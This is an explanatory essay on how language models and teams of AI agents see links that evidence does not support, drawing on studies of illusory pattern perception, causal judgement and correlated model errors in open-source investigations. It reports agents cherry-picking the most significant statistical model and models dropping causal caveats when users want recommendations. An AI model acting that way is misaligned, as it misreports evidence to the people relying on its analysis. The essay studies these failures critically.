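# When collectives of language model agents find patterns that are not there

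## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to find a pattern that is not there?

Apophenia is seeing a meaningful connection among unrelated things. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word in a 1958 monograph on the early stages of schizophrenia, describing an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy*, a psychology paper that quotes Conrad's phrase, gives an everyday example. Someone has left a newspaper open at a story about email hacking. The story has nothing to do with the people who notice it, but a person with a mild tendency to apophenia wonders whether it is a sign, and a person with active psychotic symptoms is sure that it is a warning and that somebody is monitoring their messages.

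According to *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, a paper on the philosophy of delusion, Conrad's patients first felt a tense anticipation, like an actor's before going on stage, and then found a meaning that felt like a revelation and relieved the tension. The error does not depend on these feelings, and psychologists now use the word "apophenia" for healthy people too. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a paper on dopamine and personality, treats it as a trait that people have to varying degrees.

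Experimenters can also count how often people find a pattern that is not there. Grant, Balser and colleagues (2014), in *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy*, showed 131 healthy volunteers 216 strings of 15 letters. Some strings contained a word, some a non-word and some only random letters, and the volunteers said whether they believed they had seen a word. A "yes" to a string without a word is a false positive, which a machine can also produce.

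Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, carried the idea over to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their term for the measurable form is illustory pattern perception, which they define by a subtraction:

illusory pattern perception = perceived strength of a relation − strength that the evidence supports

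A positive result means that the person or model sees more of a connection than the evidence warrants. One of their test scenarios puts the reader in the place of an administrator who tracks the staff's email and is up for promotion. The day before the decisive meeting, the number of emails between the boss and the coworker at the next desk jumps. The promotion does not come. How likely is it that the coworker had something to do with that, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal)? Mai and colleagues take 4, "uncertain", as the answer that the evidence supports, and count an average above 4 as illusory pattern perception. (They found that language models often show the tendency more strongly than people do.)

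Small changes to this story would turn the error into hallucination or bias. If a model wrote that the boss and the coworker had discussed the promotion by email, it would be hallucinating, or inventing a fact, because nothing in the story shows what the emails were about. If it found the emails more suspicious because of the coworker's nationality, it would be showing bias by giving a true fact the wrong weight. A false link can occur without either error. The emails did increase and the promotion did fall through, and the mistake is to connect them with "so". An editor who traces each statement in a report to its source will catch the invented conversation but may well miss the false link, because the two facts it connects are true.

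A spurious link is a claimed connection between people, events or organisations that does not exist, although the coincidence that prompted the claim can be real.

### Open-source analysis and the agent team

Open-source analysis, or open-source intelligence (OSINT), draws conclusions from publicly available material such as news, social media, images and records. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives the official American definition in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*. That definition also includes data that anyone can buy, and requires that the work answer a specific intelligence need. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) divide the work into collection, processing into a structured form, enrichment with names and context, analysis,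 verification against other sources, reporting, and delivery to decision-makers. They reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had concentrated on collection and analysis and had done far less on verification, the stage that should expose false links.

Much of this work consists of looking for links. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, a think-tank brief from about 2020, urged agencies to treat people, organisations, places and events as points in a network, and to let algorithms find relationships that no analyst could find by hand. Language models have since made it possible to try this on ordinary text by having agents read it.

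An agent is a language model that works in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a web search, and turns the results back into text. Reid and colleagues note that agents do best in programming, where errors surface quickly, and struggle most where nobody can verify the output immediately. A claim that two people on a list know each other, for example, is hard to verify immediately.

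Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether anyone on a regional procurement board has ties to the construction firms that keep winning the board's contracts. A typical team of agents would investigate roughly as follows.

1. A planner splits the question into tasks: list the board members and the firms' directors, fetch company filings, search the local news, look for photographs.
2. A collector runs the searches and saves what comes back.
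3. Several analysts each read part of the material and propose links. One notices that a board member and a director went to the same trade fair. Another finds that the two once lived on the same street.
4. A coordinator merges the analysts' notes, settles contradictions and decides which links go forward, or sends an analyst back for more.
5. A report writer turns the surviving links into prose. It may work only from the coordinator's notes and never see the photograph from the trade fair.

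This team is a composite, but researchers have built its parts. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), agents read pages scraped from Facebook and LinkedIn, and a "profiler" agent merges them into a single profile, using rules about which site to trust on each point when they conflict. *ProvAgent* (2026) has the most complete team, but it investigates cyber-attacks rather than open sources. A Leader proposes hypotheses, an Investigator and an Analyst gather and assess evidence, and all three share one store of findings with a Reporter. Other systems use a single agent, such as *COSINT-Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which connects people, events and scenes in Chinese open-source images and text.

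The security division of a large British telecoms company has tried a system in which a coordinator agent directs two specialists, one that searches threat intelligence and one that queries a database of software vulnerabilities. The division's analysts thought the system could save them a lot of work, according to *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Intelligence agencies have said less about their own systems. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing, and that Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms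 within two years. He expects officers to manage whole teams of agents within a decade. Edwards (2026) reports in *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* that analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, use AI to cope with the volume of data, and that the agency has opened a cyber intelligence centre to make better use of open sources. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), published in the CIA's journal, proposes networks of mixed human and AI teams, which would need substantial advances in AI.

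### Why most reported links can be false

Say the newspaper's team ends up with 200 names. Any two of them might be linked, so there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs to consider. Say 20 of these pairs have a real link and the other 19,880 have none. The team's detector catches 95% of real links, and its false-link rate (the share of unconnected pairs that it reports as connected) is 1%.

The detector will report 19 of the 20 real links (95%) and about 199 of the 19,880 pairs that have no link (1%). It will classify 99% of all pairs correctly, but only about 9% of the roughly 218 links it reports to the newspaper will be real.

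The cause is the base rate, which is the share of all pairs that are really linked. Here it is about one in a thousand, so even a rare mistake has about a thousand chances to occur for each real link. People tend to underestimate how fast the number of pairs grows as a group gets larger. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, which is why it has a better than even chance of including two people with the same birthday.

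Some variations show what moves the result. The detector still catches 95% of real links in every row.

| Case | True links reported | False links reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 20 real links, 1% false-link rate | 19 | 199 | 9% |
| The same, with a 0.1% false-link rate | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 400 people, 40 real links, 1% false-link rate | 38 | 798 | 5% |
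| Only 500 pairs compared, with all 20 real links among them, 1% false-link rate | 19 | 5 | 80% |

The last row is closer to how a human reporter works. A reporter doesn't have time for 19,900 comparisons, so they start from a tip or a suspicious contract and look at the few people around it. This misses things, but it also raises the base rate among the pairs they check, which unintentionally protects them from false patterns. A team of agents can compare everyone with everyone, but it loses that protection when it does.

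All these figures are illustrative, and in one respect they make the detector look better than it is. They are calculated as if false links occurred at random, but in practice false links probably cluster on pairs that look connected because they share a surname, a street or a trade fair. This clustering matters once a second agent looks at the same pairs.

### What a group adds

A second opinion should help a great deal. If two detectors of the quality just described make independent errors, and only the links on which both agree are reported, about 18 of the 20 real links survive, along with about 2 false ones, so 90% of the reports are right. This is the case for using a team, and *ProvAgent* makes a version of it. The paper argues that an early wrong inference in a single-agent pipeline can bias every later step, so in its system a lead must pass the Analyst's scrutiny before it enters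 the shared store.

But the whole gain depends on the detectors being independent. If both wrongly flag the same 199 pairs, requiring agreement removes none of these errors, and 9% of the joint reports are right, as before. A reader who assumes the detectors are independent will still think 90% are right.

Collective apophenia occurs when a group settles on a false link with more confidence than its pooled evidence supports. "Pooled evidence" means everything the members saw between them, with each item counted once, so five articles that repeat one press release count as one item. A team that reports a one-in-ten chance that a link exists, on evidence that supports that estimate, does not meet this definition even if the link turns out not to exist.

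A group can do worse than a lone agent at three stages. First, its members may share a starting error. If every analyst on the newspaper's team runs on the same model, and that model reads too much into trade fairs, they will all propose the same link for the same bad reason. Researchers can measure how independent different models are. Second, the members may copy one another. An analyst that had found nothing reads a colleague's note about the trade fair and changes its answer without new evidence. Third, someone may treat their agreement as confirmation. The coordinator counts four analysts in favour and passes the link on as "well supported", although all four were looking at the same photograph.

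*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same dangers for business systems in general. These include "monoculture collapse", when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs; "cascading reliability failures", when one agent's mistake spreads through the network; and "conformity bias", when agents reinforce each other's errors and arrive at a false consensus. The paper describes what could go wrong, but it does not establish how often these failures occur in teams doing open-source analysis, or whether the checks a team makes possible outweigh the errors it spreads.

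### Missed links

A system can easily reach a false-link rate of zero by reporting nothing, but it would then miss all 20 real links, and the newspaper would never learn that a board member's brother-in-law owns one of the firms. The stakes are higher for an intelligence agency. CSIS wanted machines to look for weak signals because small changes that analysts miss day by day can end in strategic surprise.

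Most detectors have something like a threshold, a level of suspicion above which they report a link. Raising it produces fewer false links but misses more real ones. Suppose a stricter setting catches only half of the real links but cuts the false-link rate to 0.01%. The newspaper now gets 10 real links and about 2 false ones, compared with 19 real and 199 false before. It has lost 9 real links and avoided about 197 false ones, so the stricter setting is better only if missing one real link does less harm than about 22 false reports.

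Which list is better depends on how it will be used. A newspaper with time to telephone everyone might prefer the long list, because a false lead would waste only an afternoon. A border agency that puts each name straight onto a watch list should not, because a false link would harm an innocent person. Any test of a safeguard therefore has to count missed links as well as false ones. Prompts that tell a model to be careful, and structured techniques (written step-by-step methods meant to guard human analysts against bias), may just make the model less likely to report any link, real or false.

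## How readily does a single language model see links that the evidence does not support?

Each analyst agent on the newspaper's team first reads its share of the material alone, so any tendency of its model to see false links affects the work before another agent can object. Mai and colleagues measured this tendency in nine language models and compared them with people. They adapted their tasks from Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky's *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), part of a line of experiments going back to Loren Chapman's work on illusory correlation in the 1960s.

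Nobody can directly observe how strong a connection seems to a model, so for each task Mai and colleagues used an answer as a proxy for perceived strength and subtracted the answer they considered neutral.

In the first task, the reader sees 39 statements about two groups of animals, such as a squirrel sharing its winter nuts with an elderly turtle or a skunk stealing a berry, and then picks a teammate from one group. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad. Good acts make up 69% of the total in each group, so Mai and colleagues expected an unbiased reader to pick each group half the time. The second task has the same structure, but the reader invests in one of two companies. One company has 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements, and the other has 8 and 4. Picking the group or company with more statements over half the time counts as illusory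 pattern perception.

The third task uses the story of the emails and the lost promotion, and a second one. In the second story, you own stock in one of three local construction companies, and your spouse runs a bed and breakfast. The families of the three companies' owners check in. Later all three companies raise their prices sharply, and your stock does well. The question is how strongly the visits were connected to your earnings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

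Mai and colleagues recruited 100 people for each task and collected 100 answers from each model. The results below exclude failed attention checks and unusable answers.

| | Picked the smaller animal group | Picked the smaller company | Average rating of the two coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer, according to Mai and colleagues | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
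| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of the models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

The models differ from people most clearly on the animals. On the companies, three of the nine picked the smaller one more often than people did. Newer models did not do reliably better: GPT-5.2, from December 2025, rated the coincidences almost two points higher than GPT-3.5 did. (Newer models than GPT-5.2 have since appeared, and Mai and colleagues did not test them.)

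### Is it a mistake to pick the larger group?

The 50% standard assumes that equal ratios give no reason to prefer either group. But the larger group also comes with twice as much evidence, and that can matter. Suppose a reader starts out with no idea how often either group behaves well, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *g* good acts out of *n*, this reader's best estimate of the chance that the next act is good is (*g* + 1) / (*n* + 2), as if they had seen one good and one bad act in advance:

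larger group: (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 19/28 = 0.679

smaller group: (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 10/15 = 0.667

The larger group is a very slightly better bet, so someone who always takes the better bet will pick it every time and get the worst possible score for illusory pattern perception without making any error.

A different prior can reverse the preference. A reader who expects animals to behave well, as if they had already seen nine good acts and one bad one from each group, gets 27/36 = 0.750 for the larger group and 18/23 = 0.783 for the smaller. So there's no single rational answer, and 50% isn't special. The instructions for the animal task also tell the reader to rely on a general impression and say that there is no right or wrong answer, which makes it even harder to call any choice an error.

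Mai and colleagues ran a control that addresses much of this objection. They gave the larger group a slightly worse record, 16 good acts and 8 bad, and left the smaller group at 9 and 4. With a uniform prior, the estimates are now 17/26 = 0.654 for the larger group and 10/15 = 0.667 for the smaller, so a reader who always takes the better bet should choose the smaller group. A similar change to the companies (14 to 8 against 8 to 4) also makes the smaller one the better bet. Four models took both versions, and in seven of the eight pairings of model and version, the model still picked the larger option significantly more than half the time.

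Even so, 50% is the wrong baseline for these results, because some models preferred one option when both records were the same size and equally good. The table therefore shows the two controls side by side. Each figure is the share of answers that picked the option that had the smaller record in the original task.

| Model | Animals, equal records | Animals, larger group has the worse ratio | Companies, equal records | Companies, larger one has the worse ratio |
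|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 31% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 28% | 64% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 35% | 46% | 40% |

In all eight comparisons, the answers shift towards the larger option, although the ratios are a reason to shift the other way. The shift is 10 to 24 percentage points for the animals and 2 to 8 points for the companies. The company shifts could easily be chance if each figure rests on about 100 answers. GPT-5.2's choice of company hardly depends on volume, at 41% against 43%.

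A stronger prior could still justify choosing the larger group. A reader who starts as if they had seen three good and three bad acts from each group gets 0.633 for the larger group and 0.632 for the smaller. Another of Mai and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain this way. They reminded three small open models (Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma) to count the good and bad statements, work out the proportions and choose on proportion alone. They also included a worked example and told the models that totals were irrelevant.

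These instructions remove any good reason, including prior expectations, for a model to prefer the larger group. DeepSeek then picked the smaller group 50% of the time, but Llama did so only 25% of the time (up from 17%) and Gemma only 24% (up from 11%). Llama and Gemma may have miscounted or judged some statements differently from the experimenters.

### Is "uncertain" the right answer to a coincidence?

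The ratings of the two stories depend on a different standard, the scale's midpoint of 4. The labels at the ends of the scale, "not at all" and "a great deal", describe how large a connection is, while "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" describe how probable it is. The midpoint label, "uncertain", describes the reader's state of knowledge. So someone who doubts the coworker was involved but can't rule it out might reasonably answer 2 or 4.

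The right rating also depends on how often the events in such coincidences are connected. Most pairs of events in an office are unrelated, which is a reason to answer below 4. But these pairs are not random. If three competing builders stayed at the same bed and breakfast and then all raised their prices, a competition authority would want to know why. I would not call a careful reader deluded for answering 5.

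Comparing the models with people avoids relying on the midpoint, but it can't show whose ratings are right, since people's 4.34 may be too high or too low. Mai and colleagues' controls are more informative. In one version of the stories, the evidence goes against a link, because the promotion decision came before the surge of emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits. In another, documents prove that the coworker swayed the committee's decision and that the three owners settled the price rises while at the bed and breakfast. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 with the contrary evidence, 6.24 with the coincidence alone and 6.98 with the proof.

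With only the coincidence to go on, GPT-5.2 therefore gave a rating 83% of the way from its rating for contrary evidence to its rating for proof. The figure is also 83% for Llama, 80% for GPT-4o and 47% for Qwen. This comparison treats the steps of the scale as equal, but it assumes nothing about the midpoint. Contrary evidence lowers the models' ratings a lot, but GPT-5.2 rates a suspicion nearly as high as a documented link, which is a problem for an editor.

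Mai and colleagues wrote eight more stories, and the four models' averages across all ten ranged from 4.54 (Qwen) to 6.17 (GPT-5.2). In most of the new stories, somebody talks to a decision-maker shortly before a decision that hurts the reader. For example, a rival restaurant's manager speaks with the health inspector, and the reader's restaurant then fails its inspection. The newspaper's agents would come across many such sequences in the procurement records.

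### Drugs that do nothing

A test with numbers leaves less room for argument about what the evidence supports. Psychologists use the contingency judgement task, in which people see a series of patients, learn who took a drug and who recovered, and then rate the drug. The relevant quantity is the difference between two recovery rates:

contingency = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

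If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and 40 of 100 untreated patients do too, the contingency between the drug and recovery is zero. People often still rate such a drug as effective. According to Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, people give special weight to cases where the cause and the outcome coincide, here the patients who took the drug and recovered.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, all with zero contingency. They modelled their instructions on an experiment on people, Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute's *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* (2021). On a scale where 0 means "non-effective" and 50 "quite effective", GPT-4o Mini's ratings averaged 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40.5 and Gemini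 1.5 Pro's 33.1. GPT-4o Mini never answered 0, the only answer Carro and colleagues count as correct.

That standard is too strict. A list of 20 patients can't rule out a modest effect, and because the scale has no negative numbers, any uncertainty pushes the average above 0. Some lists were about real drugs, and a doctor who answered 0 for paracetamol and fever based on 20 records would be wrong. Giving extra weight to coinciding cases isn't always an error either. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that someone who uses Bayes' rule to compare "the drug works" with "the drug does nothing" will also weigh the four kinds of patient unequally.

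Knowledge of real drugs does not explain the results, because the models rated invented drugs slightly higher, if anything. Uncertainty alone also seems unlikely to produce an average of 75.7. The prompts may have worsened the results by demanding a number with no explanation, and Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid the ends of a scale. The study had no human comparison group. All three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the task on models from 2026.

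*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, included a more natural task. The same three models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts that reported spurious correlations. When the prompt asked for a journalist's headline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented the correlation as causal in 17.5% of cases, Gemini in 28.9% and GPT-4o Mini in 35.4%. Earlier research had found a rate of 22% in press releases written by people. The press releases covered different research, so the comparison is rough, but it does not show the large gap that Mai and colleagues found.

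Agents that can run their own statistics make a related mistake. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents sometimes answered a research question with a firm yes when the data contained no effect. In most of these cases, the agent either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several statistical models and chose the most significant result. The second habit is much like comparing all 19,900 pairs of names, since enough attempts will turn up something by chance.

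### How the question changes the answer

In many of these tests, the model is practically asked to find a pattern. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed how much that matters. They gave five models the first five numbers of various series, some of them random, and told the models to explain each series' regularity in one sentence. This test avoids the difficulty of choosing a neutral answer, because a rule that does not fit the five numbers is wrong whatever the model's prior expectations.

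On the random series, the models replied that the numbers were random only 12.8% of the time on average. When Ishikawa and colleagues added to the prompt that the model could say so if it found no significant regularity, the figure rose to 75.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much less than the others, from 17% to 30%. OpenAI's o3 also judged all the answers. Under the original prompt, it accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers on random series, so it could apparently recognise many of its false patterns when it had to check them.

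Asking models to reason step by step helped less in Mai and colleagues' experiments. It narrowed the average gap between models and people from 31 percentage points to 20 on the animals, and from 9 to 6 on the companies. The models had rated the coincidences about 24% higher than people did, and with step-by-step reasoning they still rated them 11% higher.

The purpose of a request also affects how cautious a model's answer is, even with newer models. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on six business correlations, such as lower labour costs at firms that had adopted AI. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, for example that larger firms adopt AI more often. Between 92% and 100% of answers were cautious when the prompt asked for an academic examination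 of cause and effect, but only 7% to 18% were when it asked for management advice.

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 answer in 200 was cautious. A one-sentence follow-up request to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships raised the overall rate of cautious answers to between 73% and 100%. Okumura measured what the models wrote, so a missing caveat does not prove that a model rated the link as strong. The result could be much the same for the newspaper, because a reader of the report sees only what it contains.

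The best evidence that models can avoid seeing unsupported links comes from a task in which they are told what causes what. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) described two independent causes of the same effect to more than 20 models and compared their answers with those of 48 students. Learning that one cause is present should not change the estimated probability of the other when it is unknown whether the effect occurred. People tend to link the two causes anyway, but most of the models did not.

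Most models also did better than people at "explaining away", which means judging one possible cause less likely once another accounts for the effect. For example, if a construction firm won a contract because it was by far the cheapest, there is less reason to suspect that it had a friend on the board. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened this ability in many models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

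These results are compatible with Mai and colleagues'. Dettki and colleagues supplied the causal structure, and the models followed it more strictly than people did. In Mai and colleagues' stories, the model has to judge whether any causal structure exists, as an agent must when it reads open sources. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models tend to see causes where there are none, but adds that different models may fail in different ways and that researchers have done little to analyse these failures.

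### Reducing the tendency from inside

Mai and colleagues also looked for the source of the error in the internal activity of the three small open models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the words that activate it most. Mai and colleagues then compared the models' activity with and without a reminder.

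For the two stories, the reminder was to outline alternative explanations, weigh the evidence for and against, avoid overconfidence and acknowledge uncertainty. With this reminder, average ratings fell from 5.94 to 4.90 in Llama, from 4.14 to 3.44 in DeepSeek and from 5.12 to 3.80 in Gemma. Features related to analysis became more active, and features related to story details became less active. On the animal task, where the reminder was about proportions, features for bad behaviour became 9% to 17% more active.

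Some of this change is probably just the models processing the reminder, because a prompt that mentions alternative explanations will activate features for them whether or not those features affect the rating. Mai and colleagues tried a neutral reminder of similar length, which did not produce the same shift, but it also lacked the analytical vocabulary.

Mai and colleagues tested the features more directly by steering. They took the ten features that the reminder had changed most and pushed the model's activity in the same direction while it wrote its answer, this time without the reminder. Llama's average rating of the stories fell from 5.94 to 4.48, and it picked the smaller animal group 35% of the time instead of 17%. But steering ten random features produced about 40% of the drop in rating (to 5.31) and two-thirds of the rise in choosing the smaller group (to 29%). If the original ten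 features controlled the illusion, pushing in the opposite direction should have strengthened it, yet the rating barely moved, to 5.98, and many more answers became unusable.

Both the reminder and the steering lower ratings when the evidence is ambiguous. Mai and colleagues did not test either method on the stories that contain proof, so it is unclear whether the methods make the models better at judging evidence or only less willing to report any link, including a real one.

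## Are several agents' judgements independent of one another?

Suppose five analysts on the newspaper's team each report that a board member and a director know each other. Say that a pair like this has a 1% chance of a real link before anyone looks, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that an analyst is five times as likely to report a link when there is one as when there is none. If the analysts' errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 5 for each report:

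five independent reports: 5⁵ × 1/99 = 3,125/99, or about 32 to 1, a probability of 97%

one report and four copies of it: 5 × 1/99 = 5/99, or about 1 to 20, a probability of 5%

The copies add no evidence because they would match the original whether or not the link existed. Independent analysts may also agree often, since they are describing the same facts. They differ from copies because, when a pair has no link, one analyst's false report does not make another's more likely.

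The coordinator sees five notes proposing the same link whether the agents found it independently or copied it from one another. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves that no rule for combining reports can be right in both cases if it uses only the reports. For example, suppose two sources, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. Their answer has an 84% chance of being right if they are independent and a 70% chance if one copied the other, so any single estimate will be at least 7 percentage points off in one of the cases.

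The wording of agents' reports is a poor clue to whether their judgements are independent. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by how similar their text was. Presenting the same evidence differently changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, but a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources changed it by only 0.04.

### How many votes a group is worth

Most groups fall somewhere between five independent reports and five copies. Suppose each of *n* judgements has an error with variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is then (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). An average of *m* independent judgements would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of votes, which is how many fully independent judgements the correlated ones are worth:

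effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers. A group of *n* models counts as *n* independent votes when the correlation *r* is 0, but as only one when *r* is 1. When *r* is between 0 and 1, adding models brings the total closer to 1/*r* but never above it. At a correlation of 0.77, three models count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2 votes, and adding more can't raise the total above 1.3.

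Bara shows that the formula is exact when errors follow a bell curve and every pair of errors is equally correlated. Under those assumptions, five matching reports multiply the odds by 5 raised to the effective number of votes, which gives these results for the newspaper's link:

| Correlation between the five analysts' errors | Effective number of votes | Probability that the link is real |
|---|---|---|
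| 0 | 5.0 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 47% |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 19% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |

A correlation of 0.2 would look small in most studies, but here it turns near certainty into roughly a coin toss.

### How correlated the errors are

Agents' errors are most correlated when the agents all run the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. The answers came from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty such answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.59, so thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Averaging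 thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%.

Once you know how far off the model usually is on a question, its thirty answers are independent, in that one tells you nothing more about the next. But they all scatter around the same wrong value, so averaging them removes only the scatter. Different models were also often wrong in the same direction. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this tendency explains only a small part of the shared error. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, two models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, and the study does not identify the cause.

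The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 suspicious questions, and the average barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

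This figure is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it seems. If two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 100% for the toss of a fair coin, their forecasts are independent, but their errors are correlated because both include the result of the same toss. The variance of the toss is 1/4 and that of each forecast is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. Most of a correlation of 0.77 could therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted. Averaging can't remove that error either, so three forecasts can still fairly be counted as 1.2 votes. Spiro compares the models with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier work, not from these questions.

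Metaculus's human forecasters did much better as a group, so some of the error was avoidable. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the newspaper should worry about this kind of shared bias.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to asking whether a document supports a claim. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

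The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like them could never raise this above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous judgements would have been wrong. A coordinator that treats unanimity as near proof would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of error.

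Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so models that share a defensible minority reading count as making correlated errors. Ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine judges were still worth just 2.7 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but the comparison favours people because they also defined the right answers.

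### When both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured something different, namely how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, although random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. (These percentages are not correlations and can't go into the formula for effective votes.)

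More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On Helm, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher matched another model's wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often, and the effect was larger when both models were accurate. Using more accurate models therefore does not make their judgements independent. The pattern may have less troubling causes, though. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, which often have one tempting wrong option that would attract people as well. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer are counted as agreeing on a mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded mistakes.

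In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even stronger agreement among newer models. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which model is right.

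The comparison with the best model understates the value of voting. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.746, and the vote beat 11 of them, so voting would help a user who did not know which model was best. The vote was still much less accurate than independent votes would have been, since 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

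### Errors that pairs of models do not reveal

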